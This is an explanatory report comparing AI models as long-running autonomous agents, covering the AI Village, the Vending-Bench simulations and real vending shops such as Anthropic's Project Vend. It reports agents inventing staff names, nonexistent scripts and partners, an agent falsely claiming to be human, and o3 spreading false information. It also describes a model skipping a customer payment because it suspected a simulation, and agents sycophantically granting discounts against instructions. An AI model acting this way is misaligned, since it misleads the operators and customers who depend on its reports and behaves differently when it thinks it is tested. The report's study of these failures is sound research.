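# How AI models from different developers behave as long-running autonomous agents

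## What a long-running agent is and where models have been compared

A long-running agent is an AI language model that works towards a goal for hours, days or months by operating software tools, without a person directing each step. The model only turns text and images into more text. A program around it, called the scaffold, carries out what the model writes (a click, an email, a new price) and feeds the result back. Since 2025, several research groups and companies have given agents built on different developers' models the same open-ended task, such as raising money or running a shop, and recorded what happened. Some models stayed with the task far longer than others, and some reported on it far more truthfully. It is harder to tell how much of the difference comes from the models, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its scaffold, the notes it has kept, and the people and other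 agents it interacts with.

### How a model becomes an agent

The AI Village, a public project of the research group AI Digest, puts models from many developers into a group chat and gives them goals to pursue. Binksmith, in *How the AI Village works*, describes the cycle that each of its agents goes through, and agents elsewhere run on the same general pattern:

1. The scaffold assembles a prompt. It holds fixed instructions about the agent's situation and tools, the current goal, the agent's memory file, and the latest events: chat messages, the agent's own recent actions and the thoughts that went with them.
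2. The model reasons in text about what to do next. This text is its chain of thought, and outsiders often see only a summary that another model has written.
3. The model picks a tool and fills in a request in a fixed format, for instance to click at certain coordinates or to post a message in the chat.
4. The scaffold executes the request on the agent's computer and takes a screenshot of the result.
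5. The scaffold adds the action and the screenshot to the prompt and calls the model again. With every round the prompt grows.
6. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at one step, its context window. After 40 actions the scaffold therefore prompts the agent to write down whatever it wants to remember. The note goes onto the end of the memory file, and the rest of the session's text drops out.
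7. A new session opens with the updated memory file in the prompt, and the loop starts again.

Eventually the memory file itself grows too long. The scaffold then prompts the agent to condense it, and rejects a version that is drastically short.

Running this loop does not change the model's weights, the numbers set in training. Whatever the agent has learned since it started reaches the model through the memory file, or through documents that the agent saved and happens to reopen. AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.5*, a page about one Village agent, reports 180,314 computer actions in just under a year. At one note per 40 actions, that is about 4,500 notes. Each note kept only part of what had just happened, and later rewrites cut the notes further.

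Selection on this scale loses information. Binksmith mentions agents that forget they have a Twitter account and never post again. The Village has a search tool that lets an agent ask another AI to read the transcript for a range of past dates and answer a question about it, but the agent has to suspect a gap before it searches. In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich, who followed the Village as an outside observer, writes that summaries tend to keep a conclusion but drop the doubts about it, a loss that is harder to notice.

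A hypothetical example shows how this happens. An agent that runs an online plant shop emails its supplier to ask about delivery times and gets no answer. It estimates three days, based on what such suppliers usually need, and posts that figure on the shop's page for the time being. At the end of the session it notes, "Delivery time set to three days (supplier has not replied yet)." Two weeks later the memory file has grown too long, and the shortened version says, "Supplier delivers in three days." When a customer complains that her fern took nine days to arrive, the agent checks its memory, finds the three-day figure stated as fact, and writes to the supplier about a broken promise. The agent never meant to deceive anyone, and shortening the note was reasonable because the words in brackets seemed unnecessary.

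During the original session, the agent could have checked its log and seen that no reply had come. Kozobarich finds that agents often catch such mismatches while they still have the log, but take the conclusion as given after enough summaries. The problem is worse in a group, because a second agent may copy the claim into a shared document, where it looks like independent confirmation. This makes models harder to compare, since a false statement in an agent's third month may have been made up that day or carried over from an old summary, and the two look alike from outside.

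### Families, versions and instances

A model family is the line of models that one company releases. Anthropic's is Claude, OpenAI's consists of the GPT models and the o-series, Google's is Gemini, and xAI's is Grok. A version is a single release, such as Claude Opus 4.5. An instance is one running copy of a version, with its own accumulated memory.

The table lists model versions that recur in the records, by the date they joined the Village. The staff add new frontier models from the leading developers as they come out, so the dates roughly show the order of release, except for the first few models, which were already out when the project began. The 2025 dates come mainly from AI Digest's timeline and the list of that year's models in Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*

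| Joined the Village | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–May 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 | GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.1, o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | – |
| August–October 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 | – | Grok 4 (xAI) |
| November–December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | DeepSeek-V3.2 (DeepSeek) |
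| January–March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | Gemini 3.1 Pro | – |
| June–September 2026 | Claude Fable 5, Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-6 Luna | – | GLM-5.3 Flash (Z.ai) |

A statement about "Gemini" therefore means little without a version and a date. Gemini 3 Pro's last listed sessions in the Village were on 6 March 2026, and Gemini 3.1 Pro started there the same month. Agents also confuse models with similar names. According to AI Digest's *GPT-5.6 Luna*, invitations failed to reach the right agent after GPT-6 Luna arrived in September 2026, and the older agent began giving its full name.

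Versions of one model family can also behave very differently. A chart in AI Digest's *Claude Fable 5.1* shows Claude Opus 4.8 posting 9.6 chat messages per hour and Claude Opus 4.6 posting 0.2, while Gemini 2.5 Pro posts 10.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro posts 0.9. Whether Claude or Gemini is the more talkative agent therefore depends on which versions are compared. The rate for a single agent also varies between charts. On a chart of 16 agents on AI Digest's page for Claude Opus 4.5, the same Gemini 2.5 Pro posts 1.6 messages per hour, presumably because that chart covers a different period or chat room.

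### The AI Village

The Village has produced more material on differences between models than any single experiment could. Sage, a nonprofit, runs both the Village and AI Digest, according to *AI Village* by MATS, a fellowship programme for AI safety research. The agents have worked every weekday since the start of April 2025. In mid-2026, computing and infrastructure cost about $10,000 a month.

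Each agent has its own Linux computer with internet access, a Google Workspace account with email, and an account on the code-sharing site GitHub. The agents talk in a shared chat, which the staff have usually split into two rooms, one for the most capable model from each leading developer and one for the rest. Each model version normally runs as a single instance that keeps its memory from one goal to the next, so observers cannot separate a model's habits from the effects of its history. Claude Opus 4.5 was an exception, because the staff ran a second instance of it inside a scaffold based on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Over four months, Binksmith and his colleagues noticed no major difference in competence between the two.

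The scaffold is nearly the same for all agents. Gemini agents get two extra reminders, one about how to click and one about making only one tool call at a time, because they kept getting both wrong. DeepSeek-V3.2 can't process images, so it works only through typed commands and occasionally has to ask another agent to click something for it. These differences are small, but they affect the agents whose trouble with computers a reader might want to compare.

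The staff set a goal by posting it in the chat and repeating it in each agent's standing instructions. Tekofsky counts 16 goals between April and December 2025, each lasting one to four weeks and taking 20 to 80 hours of running time. The agents raised money for charity, wrote a story and organised an event to celebrate it, and competed to sell merchandise. Most goals required the agents to collaborate or work in parallel on the same assignment.

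From 6 July until early November 2026, each agent instead had its own goal, in a round that was meant to last two to five weeks, according to the memory file on AI Digest's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* page. Claude Fable 5 had to maximise the profit of a merchandise store, and GPT-5.6 Terra had to maximise the views of a YouTube channel. Differences between two agents in those months may therefore reflect their different goals. Since 11 November the agents have again shared a goal, which is to take a census of the world's AI agents.

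At first, anyone watching could write in the chat. Viewers helped stuck agents, sent agents on random errands and sometimes trolled them. Tekofsky says the staff closed the chat to viewers midway through the merchandise competition, which ran from 26 June to 16 July 2025, but Binksmith says viewers could write until August. Viewers therefore contributed to the agents' successes before that summer and to some of their failures. Since then, the staff have sent a message to start each goal and perhaps one to four more a week to steer the agents. Outsiders can still email the agents, but the agents now need approval before they contact a stranger. The staff introduced this rule because the agents overestimated how welcome their messages would be.

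The project has grown a great deal:

| Period | Agents | Hours per weekday |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 4 | 2 |
| July–September 2025 | 7 | 3 (from 18 July) |
| October–December 2025 | 10 | 4 (from 22 October) |
| June 2026 | over 15 | 4 |
| Later in 2026 | 27 | 8 |
| November 2026 | about 40 | 8 |

The figure of 27 comes from Kozobarich. The November figure is an estimate based on the 38 models listed in the charts on AI Digest's page for Claude Fable 5.1, plus Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon, which appear in other agents' memory files. Of the 38, fourteen are Claude versions, twelve are from OpenAI, four are Gemini versions and one is a Grok version, so an agent in the Village now works mostly alongside Claude and GPT models.

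Agents seldom leave the Village, but the staff retired Grok 4 in October 2025 because it could not use the tools, and later removed o3 after it had spread false information to the other agents for months. Comparisons of model families based on the Village's later record therefore cover only the versions that the staff kept.

Viewers can replay the sessions on the project's website, and researchers can get the full transcripts. But most published accounts come from the staff, who say they examine only a fraction of what the agents do. Episodes that make a good story are presumably the most likely to be noticed. The life stories on the agents' pages are even weaker evidence, since Claude Sonnet 5.5 writes them and they carry a warning that they may contain errors.

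### Field site, simulation, shop

Kozobarich calls the Village a field site, and Tekofsky calls its events existence proofs. Both descriptions seem right. Field observation can show that a model does something among other agents and on the open internet, under conditions no test designer had thought of. It cannot show how often the model would do it again, because the events happened only once, and nobody can rerun April 2025 with a different model in o3's place.

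A simulation can start over. In Vending-Bench, for instance, one agent runs a vending business whose customers and suppliers exist only in software, so researchers can put every model through the same opening situation several times, report an average and a spread, and change one condition while they hold the others fixed. This is the best evidence for a difference between models. Its weak point is the world it offers. Simulated customers are as gullible or as stubborn as their designers made them, and a model that takes the setting for a game may behave as one does in games. (Real settings do not fully escape the problem. Tekofsky quotes Gemini 3 Pro reasoning, on the last day of 2025, about the date "in this simulation", while it was working on the live internet.)

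When an agent runs a real business, it deals with people who haggle, joke and look for loopholes, and it can lose real money. These deployments test whether a habit seen in simulation also appears with real customers. They are poor comparisons between models because an operator typically runs one shop with one version at a time and repairs the scaffold as problems turn up. When a newer model does better, the newer scaffold may be part of the reason. A difference between models is most believable when it appears in repeated simulations and then again with real customers or in the field.

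### The behaviours under comparison

In all of these settings, observers can study whether an agent persists and how persistence fails. An agent may loop, repeating an action or a message without progress. It may also abandon a goal that is still within reach, by giving up or by drifting to other work.

In this report, overclaiming means reporting more success than the record of actions supports, whether or not the agent meant to deceive. Fabrication means presenting invented partners, contacts, data or testimonials as real.

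Some agents have distress episodes, periods when they write about despair, persecution or being trapped and their work gets worse. The term describes the writing and the work, whether or not the model feels anything.

The remaining behaviours involve other parties. Accommodation means giving in to customers or other agents at the expense of the assigned goal, as when a shopkeeping agent grants every discount requested. Cooperation between agents ranges from dividing up work to price coordination, in which competing sellers agree or reach an understanding to keep prices up, so customers pay more.

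## A simulated vending business run by one agent

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests whether an AI model that can do each step of running a vending machine can also keep doing them for months. The steps are ordering drinks and snacks, filling the slots, setting prices, and collecting the cash, repeated every week. Backlund and Petersson, who founded Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models by having them run businesses, chose the job because each step is easy. In February 2025, the best models sometimes kept the business going, but every model also had runs in which it failed, usually because the agent had looked for a delivery a few hours too early.

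### The original benchmark

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate the machine. It can search the web, read and send email, and check its storage room and its cash. It delegates all physical tasks to a subordinate agent, which restocks the machine, sets prices, collects money and counts what is left in the slots. Each tool call takes between five minutes and five hours of simulated time. The agent can also skip to the next morning, when it receives a list of sales and any new email.

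To buy stock, the agent searches the web for wholesalers and writes to them. If the address is real, GPT-4o replies as the wholesaler, using information about the company, and the goods arrive a few days after the order. A formula determines customer purchases. Each product has a reference price, a base level of daily sales and a price elasticity, which is the percentage by which sales change when the price rises by one percent. With an elasticity of −2, for example, pricing a soda 10% above its reference would reduce its sales by about 20%. The program then adjusts sales for weekday, month, weather and product variety, and adds random noise.

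The model sees only the last 30,000 tokens of its history (a token is a word or a piece of one). It can save notes in a scratchpad and two kinds of database, with no size limit. Unlike agents in the AI Village, it isn't prompted to write notes and has to decide to do so itself.

A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is net worth, which is the sum of cash in hand, cash still in the machine, and unsold stock at wholesale price. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times, and each run took 5 to 10 hours. For comparison, one person who had never seen the task played it for five hours through a chat interface.

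| Model | Mean net worth | Worst run | Units sold (mean) | Day on which sales stopped (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 86 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 | 67 (end of run) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 | 35 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $420 | 473 | 71 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 89 | 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 | 8 |
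| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 104 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 | 65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 118 | 25 |

Results varied widely between runs, which the averages don't show. Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned by far the most on average, but it made a profit in only three of its five runs, against four of five for o3-mini, and in its worst run it sold nothing. Gemini 1.5 Flash's average comes from one good run. In the other four it failed within days, before its first sale. (Gemini 2.0 Pro's mean and worst result are identical, so its row probably reports a single run.) The human result is also a weak basis for comparison, because it comes from one person who got through 67 simulated days, while o3-mini reached day 222. That person kept selling to the end, though, and thought bankruptcy very unlikely even over many attempts.

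In its best run, Sonnet checked its balance every day and routinely emailed a supplier when stock ran low. It also asked the subordinate agent what it had done, while other models mostly just gave instructions. Sonnet noticed that sales were higher on weekends, which the human player missed. However, it wrote long daily summaries but never reread them, and in its most valuable run it kept ordering new goods while older ones sat in storage. Of the ten runs by Sonnet and o3-mini, only one ended with more than $500 in cash, so unsold stock made up much of the winning score.

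All the models became less active over time, with a marked drop after about day 120. For long stretches, o3-mini only skipped to the next morning. Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee for GPT-4o mini, which should have made business easier, but sales didn't rise and the model tended to get stuck in a loop of waiting.

### From a misread delivery to the FBI

Most of the breakdowns began with the same mistake. A supplier's confirmation email gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent assumed the goods had arrived, although they might not come until later in the day. It told a subordinate agent to restock, and the subordinate reported that the items weren't there. The models then settled on an explanation for the missing items and acted on it, rather than checking again in the afternoon as a person would.

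Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. After the failed restocking, the model also wrongly concluded that the business would fail after ten days without sales. A run ends only after ten days of unpaid fees, and the model still had nearly all its money. It searched for emergency contacts, wrote to an "executive team", and then announced that it was closing the business. The simulation has no way to close a business, so it kept charging the $2 fee. Sonnet treated the charges as theft and emailed the FBI to report a cybercrime.

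Whenever an agent stops using its tools, the scaffold sends a standard message telling it to continue its mission. Sonnet replied that the business was dead and no mission could continue. It answered later reminders with imitation entries from a crime database, then a notice about the laws of physics, and finally an empty message. The run continued for nearly 700 messages after its "final response." By its own count, Sonnet had lost $24 and had $476 left, which is also the lowest final net worth of any Sonnet run.

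Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage only once, before an order had arrived, and wrongly concluded that the supplier had taken $272.50 and sent nothing. It emailed the supplier every day, shortening the deadlines in its legal threats from 30 days to one second. One late email demanded $30,926.50, although the goods had arrived long before that email. Meanwhile, the daily fee used up the model's money.

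In its worst run, o3-mini misread a delivery in the same way and looked for someone who could fix the problem. Then it stopped making tool calls and only described them, repeatedly writing that it would advance to the next day. This continued for about 1,300 messages, until the run ended. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave up, writing that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its starting balance.

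One agent, Gemini 2.0 Flash, recovered after declaring its business a failure early on. Hundreds of messages after that declaration, it begged for anything else to do and wrote of being trapped in a "digital prison". It then began to narrate itself as a character in a story. The character opened an old email, noticed the date, and realized that the goods had arrived after the agent tried to restock. The agent then restocked the machine and made some sales.

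The models reacted differently to the same trigger. Both Claude models turned to lawyers and authorities, while both Gemini models fell into despair. A later Gemini version also had distress episodes in the AI Village. Still, these traces are weak evidence that models from the same developer share a temperament, because there are very few of them and papers print their most striking ones. Sonnet's second-shortest run was much less dramatic. The model blamed poor sales on the machine's location and started looking into permits for a new one.

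### Whether a full memory explains the failures

Backlund and Petersson conclude that growing input can't fully explain why the agents fail. An agent sees only its last 30,000 tokens, and if long input confuses a model, sales should falter while that window is still filling. They compared the average day on which sales stopped with the average day on which the window became full for nine models. On average, Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its window was full, and Haiku stopped 24 days before. Across the nine models, the correlation between the two days was 0.167, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

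That correlation depends heavily on one model. Gemini 2.0 Pro, which probably had only one run, stopped selling on day 25 but didn't fill its window until day 111. Among the other eight models, the correlation is 0.81. This doesn't prove that a full memory causes failure, since a model that spends many messages on each simulated day will fill its window and reach the 2,000-message limit on earlier dates. But the figure of 0.167 gives the argument little support.

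A direct experiment provides more convincing evidence. Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini memory windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and it did worse with more memory. This suggests that forgetting was not the main problem, since more memory should then have helped. The printed breakdowns also support this conclusion, because they began when the model misunderstood a delivery date it had remembered. However, the experiment tested only one small model, with five runs per setting.

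### A harder year

Later in 2025 Andon Labs released a successor, described in *Vending-Bench 2*. The starting money and daily fee are unchanged, but the agent now has to last a full simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. In the prompt, the agent is Charles Paxton, an AI agent who works for a company called Vendings and Stuff and can expect no help from it. According to the prompt, the agent will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year, so unsold stock counts for nothing and an agent can no longer score well by filling its storage room. According to an unsigned web summary, *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the prompt also includes a context window limit of 69,000 tokens, a charge for the text the agent produces, and a warning that payments are irreversible.

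The company has made the simulation harder, based on its experience running real vending machines. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or don't deliver what they promised, and even the honest ones try to charge as much as they can. Deliveries may arrive late, a supplier that has been reliable for months may go out of business, and unhappy customers can demand refunds at any time. The agent has better tools for notes and reminders to help it handle these problems.

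Andon Labs finds two things that high scorers tend to share. They use their tools at a steady rate through the whole year, which the models of early 2025 could not do, and they buy cheaply, because they either haggle persistently or find better suppliers. (Some also bargain with invented quotes.)

OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was weak at buying, and an agent that buys at its prices will earn little even if it is otherwise well organized. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* quotes the company, which attributed the model's poor performance mostly to "having too much trust in its environment and its suppliers". GPT-5.1 once paid a supplier before receiving an order specification, and the supplier turned out to have gone out of business. It also bought energy drinks at $6 and soda at $2.40 a can, while Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda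 in one of its September 2026 runs.

Claude Fable 5.2 tended towards distrust. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, summarises what Andon Labs wrote about this model. It recognised the benchmark and correctly recalled from the paper that every product has a price elasticity, a reference price and a base sales figure. When a supplier went bankrupt, it suspected a trap, and it took customers' complaints for exam questions. It placed only small orders, which didn't qualify for wholesale prices, and it bargained so weakly that it paid 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs says this caution was only part of the reason for its low score, as its memory was also poor.

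Suspecting a simulation can also make a model bolder. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that an earlier version, Claude Fable 5, reasoned that it could skip a payment to a customer because customers were only part of the simulation. A model's final balance therefore depends partly on what it believes about the test and what it thinks that belief permits. *Vending-Bench 2* publishes one number per model. *AutoVend* (2026), a paper on a newer vending benchmark with several sites, criticizes final outcomes in general for revealing little about why an agent succeeded or failed.

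### How much a rank is worth

The table combines the leaderboard's top ten on 23 September 2026 with newer results. The results for GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published a day later. The two results from November come from 新智元.

| Model | Developer | Final balance (mean) | Stated margin | Date of source |
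|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | $16,484 | – | November 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 | ± $1,074 | September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 | – | September 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 | ± $2,094 | September 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | $10,937 | ± $1,181 | September 2026 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 | – | September 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | $9,628 | – | November 2026 |
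| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | $9,619 | ± $1,338 | September 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 | – | September 2026 |
| Grok 4.6 | xAI | $9,047 | ± $1,604 | September 2026 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | $8,314 | ± $1,084 | September 2026 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | $8,164 | ± $787 | September 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | $8,018 | ± $1,367 | September 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | $7,524 | ± $1,346 | September 2026 |
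| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | $7,343 | ± $373 | September 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | $5,422 | – | September 2026 |

This list omits about five models that scored higher than Fable 5.2, which ranked twelfth by mid-November but has only six models above it here. All of the models are probably still far below the highest achievable balance. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks benchmarks, cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000 in the year, nearly four times Gemini 4 Carbon's balance. The human result in the original benchmark, by contrast, came from a person who played the simulation.

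Claude Opus 5 ranks one place above Claude Opus 4.7, with an average $245 higher. Whether that gap is meaningful depends on how much the two averages would change if Andon Labs ran both models another five times. The leaderboard gives a margin for this uncertainty but doesn't define it, and the company has used two definitions elsewhere. In the 2025 paper, margins were one standard deviation, the typical distance of a single run from the average. On Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, a test of spatial reasoning, error bars show the standard error, the typical distance of an average from the value that endless repetition would give. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, so with five runs it is less than half as large.

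If the leaderboard shows standard errors, the uncertainty of the difference between the two Claude models is

$$\sqrt{2{,}094^2 + 1{,}181^2} \approx \$2{,}404,$$

about ten times the gap. If it shows standard deviations, that figure has to be divided by √5, which leaves about $1,075, still more than four times the gap. A common rule of thumb asks for a difference of at least twice its uncertainty. By either definition the order of Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 is close to a coin toss.

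Whether the margins are standard deviations or standard errors matters for GPT-6 Astra's $4,333 lead over Opus 5. The lead is about 4.1 times its uncertainty if they are standard deviations, but only 1.8 times if they are standard errors. The difference also matters to anyone relying on a single run. If Opus 5's margin of $2,094 is a standard deviation, a typical year ends with between about $9,100 and $13,300. If it is a standard error, the range widens to about $6,500 to $15,900, and a year at the low end is close to the average for a much weaker model.

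More runs would narrow these ranges, but they cost money. Andon Labs says one simulated year costs $810 in fees with GPT-6 Astra, $476 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $104 with GPT-6 Sol, and it ran each of the three newest models it tested six times. In the same post, Andon Labs announces that a Grok model has beaten the newest Claude Opus for the first time. The gap is about $1,300, and if the margins of error resemble those of the neighbouring models, another six runs could well reverse it. Inc. Russia reported in July 2026 that the researchers themselves regarded Vending-Bench as a source of individual observations, with too little data to compare the reliability of different models confidently.

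Some differences are too large to attribute to chance, including several within one model family. Grok 4.3 ended its year with an average of $35, Grok 4.5 with $3,887 and Grok 4.7 with $10,537. Anthropic's models did not improve steadily in this way. Opus 5.5 made less than Opus 5, though perhaps by chance, and Fable 5.1 made about half as much as Opus 5 and less than the older Opus 4.6.

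## Real shops run by AI agents

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic let one of its models run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Andon Labs built the setup, in part to see how well its simulated vending business predicts a real one. In the simulation, most breakdowns had begun with a misread delivery date. The office agent kept track of its stock well enough but lost money by giving in to customers. Anthropic suspects that this came from the way it trains its models to be helpful.

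### A month in the office

The shop in Anthropic's *Project Vend* was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it under the name Claudius. According to its prompt, Claudius owned the machine, had to make a profit by selling popular products from wholesalers, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes and change prices, and it talked to its customers, Anthropic employees, on Slack. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee. They also posed as the wholesalers, and Claudius didn't know that its emails reached no one outside the experiment.

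Claudius was good at finding suppliers. When an employee asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two. After another employee suggested taking pre-orders, it announced a "Custom Concierge" service. Employees started trying to make it misbehave as soon as they could chat with it, but it refused to sell sensitive items or explain how to make harmful substances.

Claudius was much worse at making money. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It raised a price in response to high demand only once, by 45 cents on a citrus fruit. It kept charging $3 for Coke Zero after a customer pointed out that the staff fridge nearby had the same drink for free. For a while, it told customers to send payments to a made-up account on the payment app Venmo.

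The most expensive mistake began when an employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a metal about as dense as gold, and others wanted one too. Claudius quoted prices for these "specialty metal items" without looking up what they cost, then bought many cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. Futurism, citing The New Yorker, reports that one day's tungsten sale cut the shop's net worth by 17%. According to Inc., net worth fell from roughly $1,000 to around $770 over the period covered by Anthropic's chart, which The Decoder gives as 13 March to 17 April 2025.

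### How a discount became a loss

Discounts lost the shop money more slowly. Employees asked for them on Slack, and Claudius issued codes. Other customers then cited those codes to ask for lower prices on items Claudius had already quoted, and it agreed. It also gave some items away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube.

Claudius also offered Anthropic employees a 25% discount. When one of them asked whether this was wise, since 99% of its customers were Anthropic employees, Claudius called this an "excellent point". After more discussion, it announced that it would simplify its prices and end discount codes, but Anthropic reports that it was offering them again within days.

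A shop that gives a 25% discount has to set its list price at least a third above cost to avoid a loss. If it buys a snack for $3.00 and prices it at $3.60, an employee with the discount pays $2.70 and the shop loses 30 cents. An agent that hasn't checked its costs can't tell which discounts it can afford.

### The blue blazer

For about a day, Claudius also claimed to be human. On the afternoon of 31 March, it referred to a conversation about restocking with Sarah, an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to look for other restocking services. That night it claimed to have signed the original contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in the television cartoon The Simpsons. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

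Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes. Claudius then tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Eventually it noticed that the date was 1 April. Its notes described a meeting that never happened, in which security explained that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. Claudius told its customers this story and went back to work.

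Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode, but mentions that parts of the setup were deceptive. For instance, Claudius's instructions described email, but it was using Slack. The episode resembles the Vending-Bench run in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet emailed the FBI. Both agents got a fact about restocking wrong, became suspicious of their business partners and contacted people responsible for security, but only Claudius recovered.

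### The customer's wish as the agent's task

In its first post, Anthropic speculated that Claude's training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests. Developers train chat models to satisfy the person writing to them, who is usually the person they work for. In a shop, however, customers write to the model every few minutes, while the owner's wish for profit is stated in its instructions. An agent trained this way may treat "Can I have a discount?" as a task to complete, whereas a shopkeeper would consider whether to agree.

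If this is right, mistakes should mostly favour the customer, and the agent should make things up when the truth would disappoint. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes both patterns. By then, six different models were running the company's seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. The machines had sold over $14,000 worth of goods to more than 500 people, but none of the agents had made a meaningful profit. Andon Labs calls all of the agents "very sycophantic", meaning that they tried very hard to please. They commonly gave discounts after being explicitly told not to, though reminding them of the profit goal could correct this.

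According to Andon Labs, nearly all the deception it found was an agent making something up to please a customer. The most direct evidence is a chain of thought from gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model. Someone from Andon Labs asked the agent who made sure that prices were fair, and it described a pricing team that didn't exist. When he asked for the team's names, the model acknowledged in its reasoning that it had none and shouldn't fabricate them, but also wrote, "But user wants names." It then gave him four. In another conversation, OpenAI's GPT-5 falsely claimed to have a script that filled Amazon shopping carts. When questioned, it gave the script's name and inputs, and it never admitted that the script didn't exist.

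Helpfulness can't explain all of the agent's problems, though. Selling Irn-Bru to the customer who wanted it would have pleased the customer and made the shop a large profit, so an agent pursuing either goal should have ordered it. Poor memory, missing tools and unusual customers may each account for some of the problems.

Forgetting may explain the discount codes, since an agent that loses sight of its promise to stop will grant the next request even if it has no tendency to please customers. But Claude Sonnet 4 made far worse deals within a single conversation, where it didn't need to remember anything from the previous week to see the problem. During a "Happy Hour" at one of Andon Labs' machines, a customer asked to buy credit for later, and the agent offered him $50 of credit for $1. A second customer ordered 1,000 of these. The agent first promised him $1,000 of credit for his $1,000,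 then raised the amount to $50,000 when he asked it to do the maths correctly. It then let him pay the $1,000 out of his new credit.

During the same Happy Hour, the agent agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. When someone asked whether the promotion was financially viable, the agent wrote to Andon Labs that it owed goods costing about $493,000 against $40 in revenue. It eventually cancelled the orders. Andon Labs attributes this to poor general judgement as well as eagerness to please. That seems right, since even a very generous human shopkeeper would know he had no truck to sell. GPT-5.1's trust in overpriced suppliers in the Vending-Bench simulation also looks more like poor judgement than a wish to please customers.

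The report is little help in comparing developers because it doesn't compare how often their models misbehaved. Of its eight examples, five come from Claude Sonnet 4, two from gpt-oss-20b and one from GPT-5. The ruinous deals are all Claude's and the examples of deception all come from OpenAI's models, but Andon Labs chose the examples to illustrate problems, so this split may not reflect a real difference between the models. The report does make it unlikely that only Claude is eager to please.

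### Better tools and a chief executive

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) reports on a second phase, in which the company tried to fix Claudius's failures with better tools. Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 also replaced Sonnet 3.7. The new scaffold showed Claudius what it had paid for each item and gave it software for keeping track of customers and orders. Claudius could also check prices in a web browser, set itself reminders, and create payment links to collect money before ordering anything.

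The business, which Claudius had named "Vendings and Stuff", added a second machine in San Francisco and one each in New York and London. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic says one of the changes that helped most was a requirement in the prompt that Claudius research the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic.

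Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as Claudius's chief executive. It set sales targets and decided on financial requests. After it arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. If the customer keeps the goods, a full refund costs the shop as much revenue as four 25% discounts on the same item. Seymour Cash refused over 100 requests to treat a customer leniently but approved about eight times as many.

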